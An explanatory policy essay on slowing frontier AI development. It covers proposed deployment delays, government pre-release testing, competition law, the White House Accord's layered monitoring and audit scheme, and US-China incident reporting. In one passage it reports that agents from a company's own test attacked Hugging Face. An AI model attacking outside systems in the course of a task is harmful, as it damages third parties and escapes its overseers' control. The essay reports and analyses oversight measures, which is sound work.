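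The gap between the two figures is roughly what one would expect from the table above. A company that chooses to wait three months does so alone, whereas a law would make its rivals wait too. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own period over time, according to Amodei. The company has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. While delaying training of its next model, it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which gives some idea of how much safety work had been left undone for lack of staff.

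Two weeks is short even at the pace of AI development, and 90 days is long. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. If it finished the July model in the middle of the month, a 90-day rule would have kept staff from using that model to build successors until mid-October, when the third model was complete or nearly so. The company would always have been building with a model one or two generations old. Such a rule would probably slow it down considerably, as Amodei intends.

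A company would show compliance through its records of which model did which work, which embedded evaluators could read. The exemption for safety research would be open to dispute, because a tool that makes training more reliable serves both safety and capability. The company also decides whether a model "advances the frontier" and when its training is finished, which starts the clock. An evaluator would have to question these decisions as the company made them, since they would look reasonable on paper afterwards.

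The rule limits only internal deployment, so a company could still sell the model on the first day. Competitors could then buy access and use the model in their own research, which could weaken the rule unless the law also covered customers. A legislator who cared about release could apply the same waiting period to both internal deployment and release.

### Testing with the power to block

Government testers who could block a release would change a company's incentives more than any private promise. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government examines frontier models before their public release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Amodei wanted the government to go further, with compulsory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the power to block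 models that failed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Such a rule requires an agency with its own experts, access to the final model well before launch and written criteria for refusing it. Compliance would be easy to check, because a company can't sell a model to the public in secret. The main danger is that the agency decides badly. Askell and colleagues warn that regulators who can't measure a system's risks may be too strict or too lenient. The drug studies suggest that officials working to a deadline may let more problems through, and a government under pressure to beat China could simply approve everything. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June showed that American officials can already keep a model off the market, but they did it with few published rules.

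By November Amodei had expanded the proposal into what he calls "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation" with five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and auditing, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and allow for controlling the pace of frontier development more generally. Amodei opposes using federal law to block stricter state laws, and he would keep existing liability law, so a company couldn't escape a lawsuit merely by following the rules.

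thezvi thinks the proposal depends on details that Amodei hasn't supplied. The leading companies already test their models before release and let third parties do so, but testing holds back a release only if someone has decided in advance which results would do so. thezvi also doubts that a rule requiring risk reports could prevent companies from complying only on paper. Anthropic, for example, wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps its own policy separately.

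Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, thinks the weak point is the regulator. He complains that Amodei's essay deals at length with making AI trustworthy but ignores how to keep the officials who could shut it down trustworthy, Freedom Bunker reports. Leaving the courts and the states free to act partly reduces this danger, since a company that a captured agency had approved could still face a lawsuit or a stricter state law. It does not stop an official from blocking a safe model for political reasons. A right of appeal and a time limit on each decision would help with that, though they would put some time pressure on the testers.

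### Competition law and the charge of a cartel

Companies that agree to hold products back may break competition law, which in the United States forbids agreements that restrain trade. In September Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will require government support. But Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation to begin coordinating, and that international coordination was where it clearly needed official help, according to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

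They may have had different measures in mind. Altman was talking about independent auditors, shared safety standards and the structured safety documents that OpenAI prepares before large training runs, all of which a company can adopt on its own. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed that none of them would release a model before March, they would be jointly withholding products from customers, which is much closer to what competition law exists to prevent. An agreement on which tests a model must pass falls between the two. It could delay a launch, but each company could still release its own model as soon as it was ready.

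Askell and colleagues compare safety races with price wars. Companies would gain by agreeing to avoid either one, but a price war benefits customers, while a race to the bottom on safety hurts the public. Someone would have to judge whether a particular agreement prevents a safety race or a price war, and companies have an obvious interest in presenting price-fixing as a safety measure. A legal requirement avoids most of the problem, because companies that obey the same rule haven't made an agreement with one another.

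Some critics think the leading companies want rules to protect their position. Le Pogam argues that if the requirements cover only companies with large legal budgets, those companies will shape the rules and use them to keep newcomers out. Scientific American reports similar suspicions about Anthropic's plan to convene governments, researchers and rival companies, which the company announced days after confidentially filing for a share offering. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call to slow down, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that would be bound, and the positions fit both sides' commercial interests.

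Rules that apply only to frontier developers don't burden a start-up until it nears the frontier. It would then face costs that its older rivals can spread over far more customers, and it may have had no say in the standards. A government could reduce the older companies' advantage by writing the tests itself, paying for them and publishing the criteria. It could also refuse to approve any agreement that mentions prices, customers or shared launch dates.

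### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that sets out four layers of control. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes them, each company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking, and an internal team checks whether the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses both, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

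The Accord could improve reviews, particularly at companies that had no outside evaluator. But it does not set a minimum review length, name a common auditor or specify a testing method, and it gives no one the power to block a release. It is also voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, so a company that abandoned it would probably lose only some of its reputation and perhaps some favour with the White House.

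The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. This is probably the most useful part for coordination, because it gives them an official reason to meet, and they could use the meetings to agree on the tests a model must pass before release. As of December 2026, the next official step is a report on the risks and opportunities of AI from the interagency Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. The report is due within 120 days of the announcement, so around the beginning of February 2027.

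Experience in other industries suggests that voluntary schemes last longer when a regulator backs them. Askell and colleagues compare two American programmes. The nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice, generally has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. One likely reason is that the Institute has an agreement with the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the scheme and impose meaningful sanctions.

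Private commitments by AI companies can lapse. When Anthropic expected that other developers would not promise to pause if they lacked adequate safeguards, it replaced its own promise to do so. thezvi quotes Amodei as saying that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Altman said in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and OpenAI canceled a planned launch that month. Such statements have not yet been tested at a company that is losing customers quickly.

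### The United States and China

In September, after Xi Jinping visited Trump in Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. The status of both was unclear in December, according to Free Press Journal, which cites the South China Morning Post. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at November's APEC summit in Shenzhen.

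An incident channel might reduce the temptation to rush releases if each government learned that the other was also having trouble with its models, though it would not directly delay any release. The two sides would first have to agree on what to report. The agents that attacked Hugging Face hurt nobody and came from a company's own test, so one government might call the attack an accident and the other a matter for the company. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wants the governments to align their definitions and decide which incidents they must report. He also supports compulsory incident reporting.

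Chinese researchers who favour incident reporting still reject pacing. At a forum in Hong Kong after Amodei and Altman published their latest essays, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". He thought regulators should not hold back progress over a single worry. Gong said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful figures with vested interests, and pointed to civil aviation, which has strict safety rules and continues to innovate.

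Aviation is an awkward example for an opponent of delays, because a manufacturer can't sell an airliner until a regulator has certified it. Gong may well accept a similar rule for AI, since a required review before release is compatible with fast development. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, and American developers test for similar abilities. Xue Lan, the dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits, which is a reason to test before release even for those who oppose slowing development. China and the United States may therefore be closer to agreeing on which tests a model must pass before release than on how fast to build it.

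An agreement about releases would also be easier to check than one about training. Amodei accepts that verifying compliance would be a challenge in any deal with authoritarian governments. Checking a promise to slow training in China would require inspectors in data centres or very good intelligence, but releases are public. Chinese companies often publish their weights, so American testers could run the agreed tests on the day a model came out. They couldn't tell whether the company had run the tests beforehand, though a bad failure would suggest that it hadn't. By then it would be too late to recall the model, so any penalty would have to apply to the company's next one, for example through tighter limits on chips.

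China has no comprehensive AI law, but Beijing confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on one, building on its rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. A law requiring tests before release would do more for coordination than a dialogue, even if Chinese officials never used the word "pacing".

### Whether the United States could regulate alone

Amodei argues that the United States can take reasonable precautions without waiting for China, because the American lead is large enough and there are other ways to restrain China. thezvi agrees and would go further. Amodei backs three bills, which thezvi lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. If the estimate that Chinese developers gain much of their progress by following American releases is at least partly right, longer reviews in the United States would not shorten the real lead at all.

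The rivals that put the most pressure on a launch date are mostly American, and a federal law could make all of them wait. Askell and colleagues raise the objection that AI companies can relocate, so a strict country may drive them elsewhere. The European Union's rules cover any company that offers a model on its market, wherever the company is based. A similar American law would weaken the incentive to relocate, because few developers would give up American customers to avoid a few weeks of testing.

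A national law would have less effect on downloadable foreign models, because anyone can copy them once they are online. American companies would lose some business to these models during a longer review. In response, a regulator could shorten the American tests for any dangerous ability that a foreign model already offers and keep the full testing period for other dangerous abilities.

The political obstacle is larger than the practical one. Trump disagreed with the call for a slowdown, and in September his administration chose what he called self-policing. A state could act first, as California and New York have done on transparency, but it would have to defend a fixed testing period against companies, and possibly against a federal government that wanted a single national rule.
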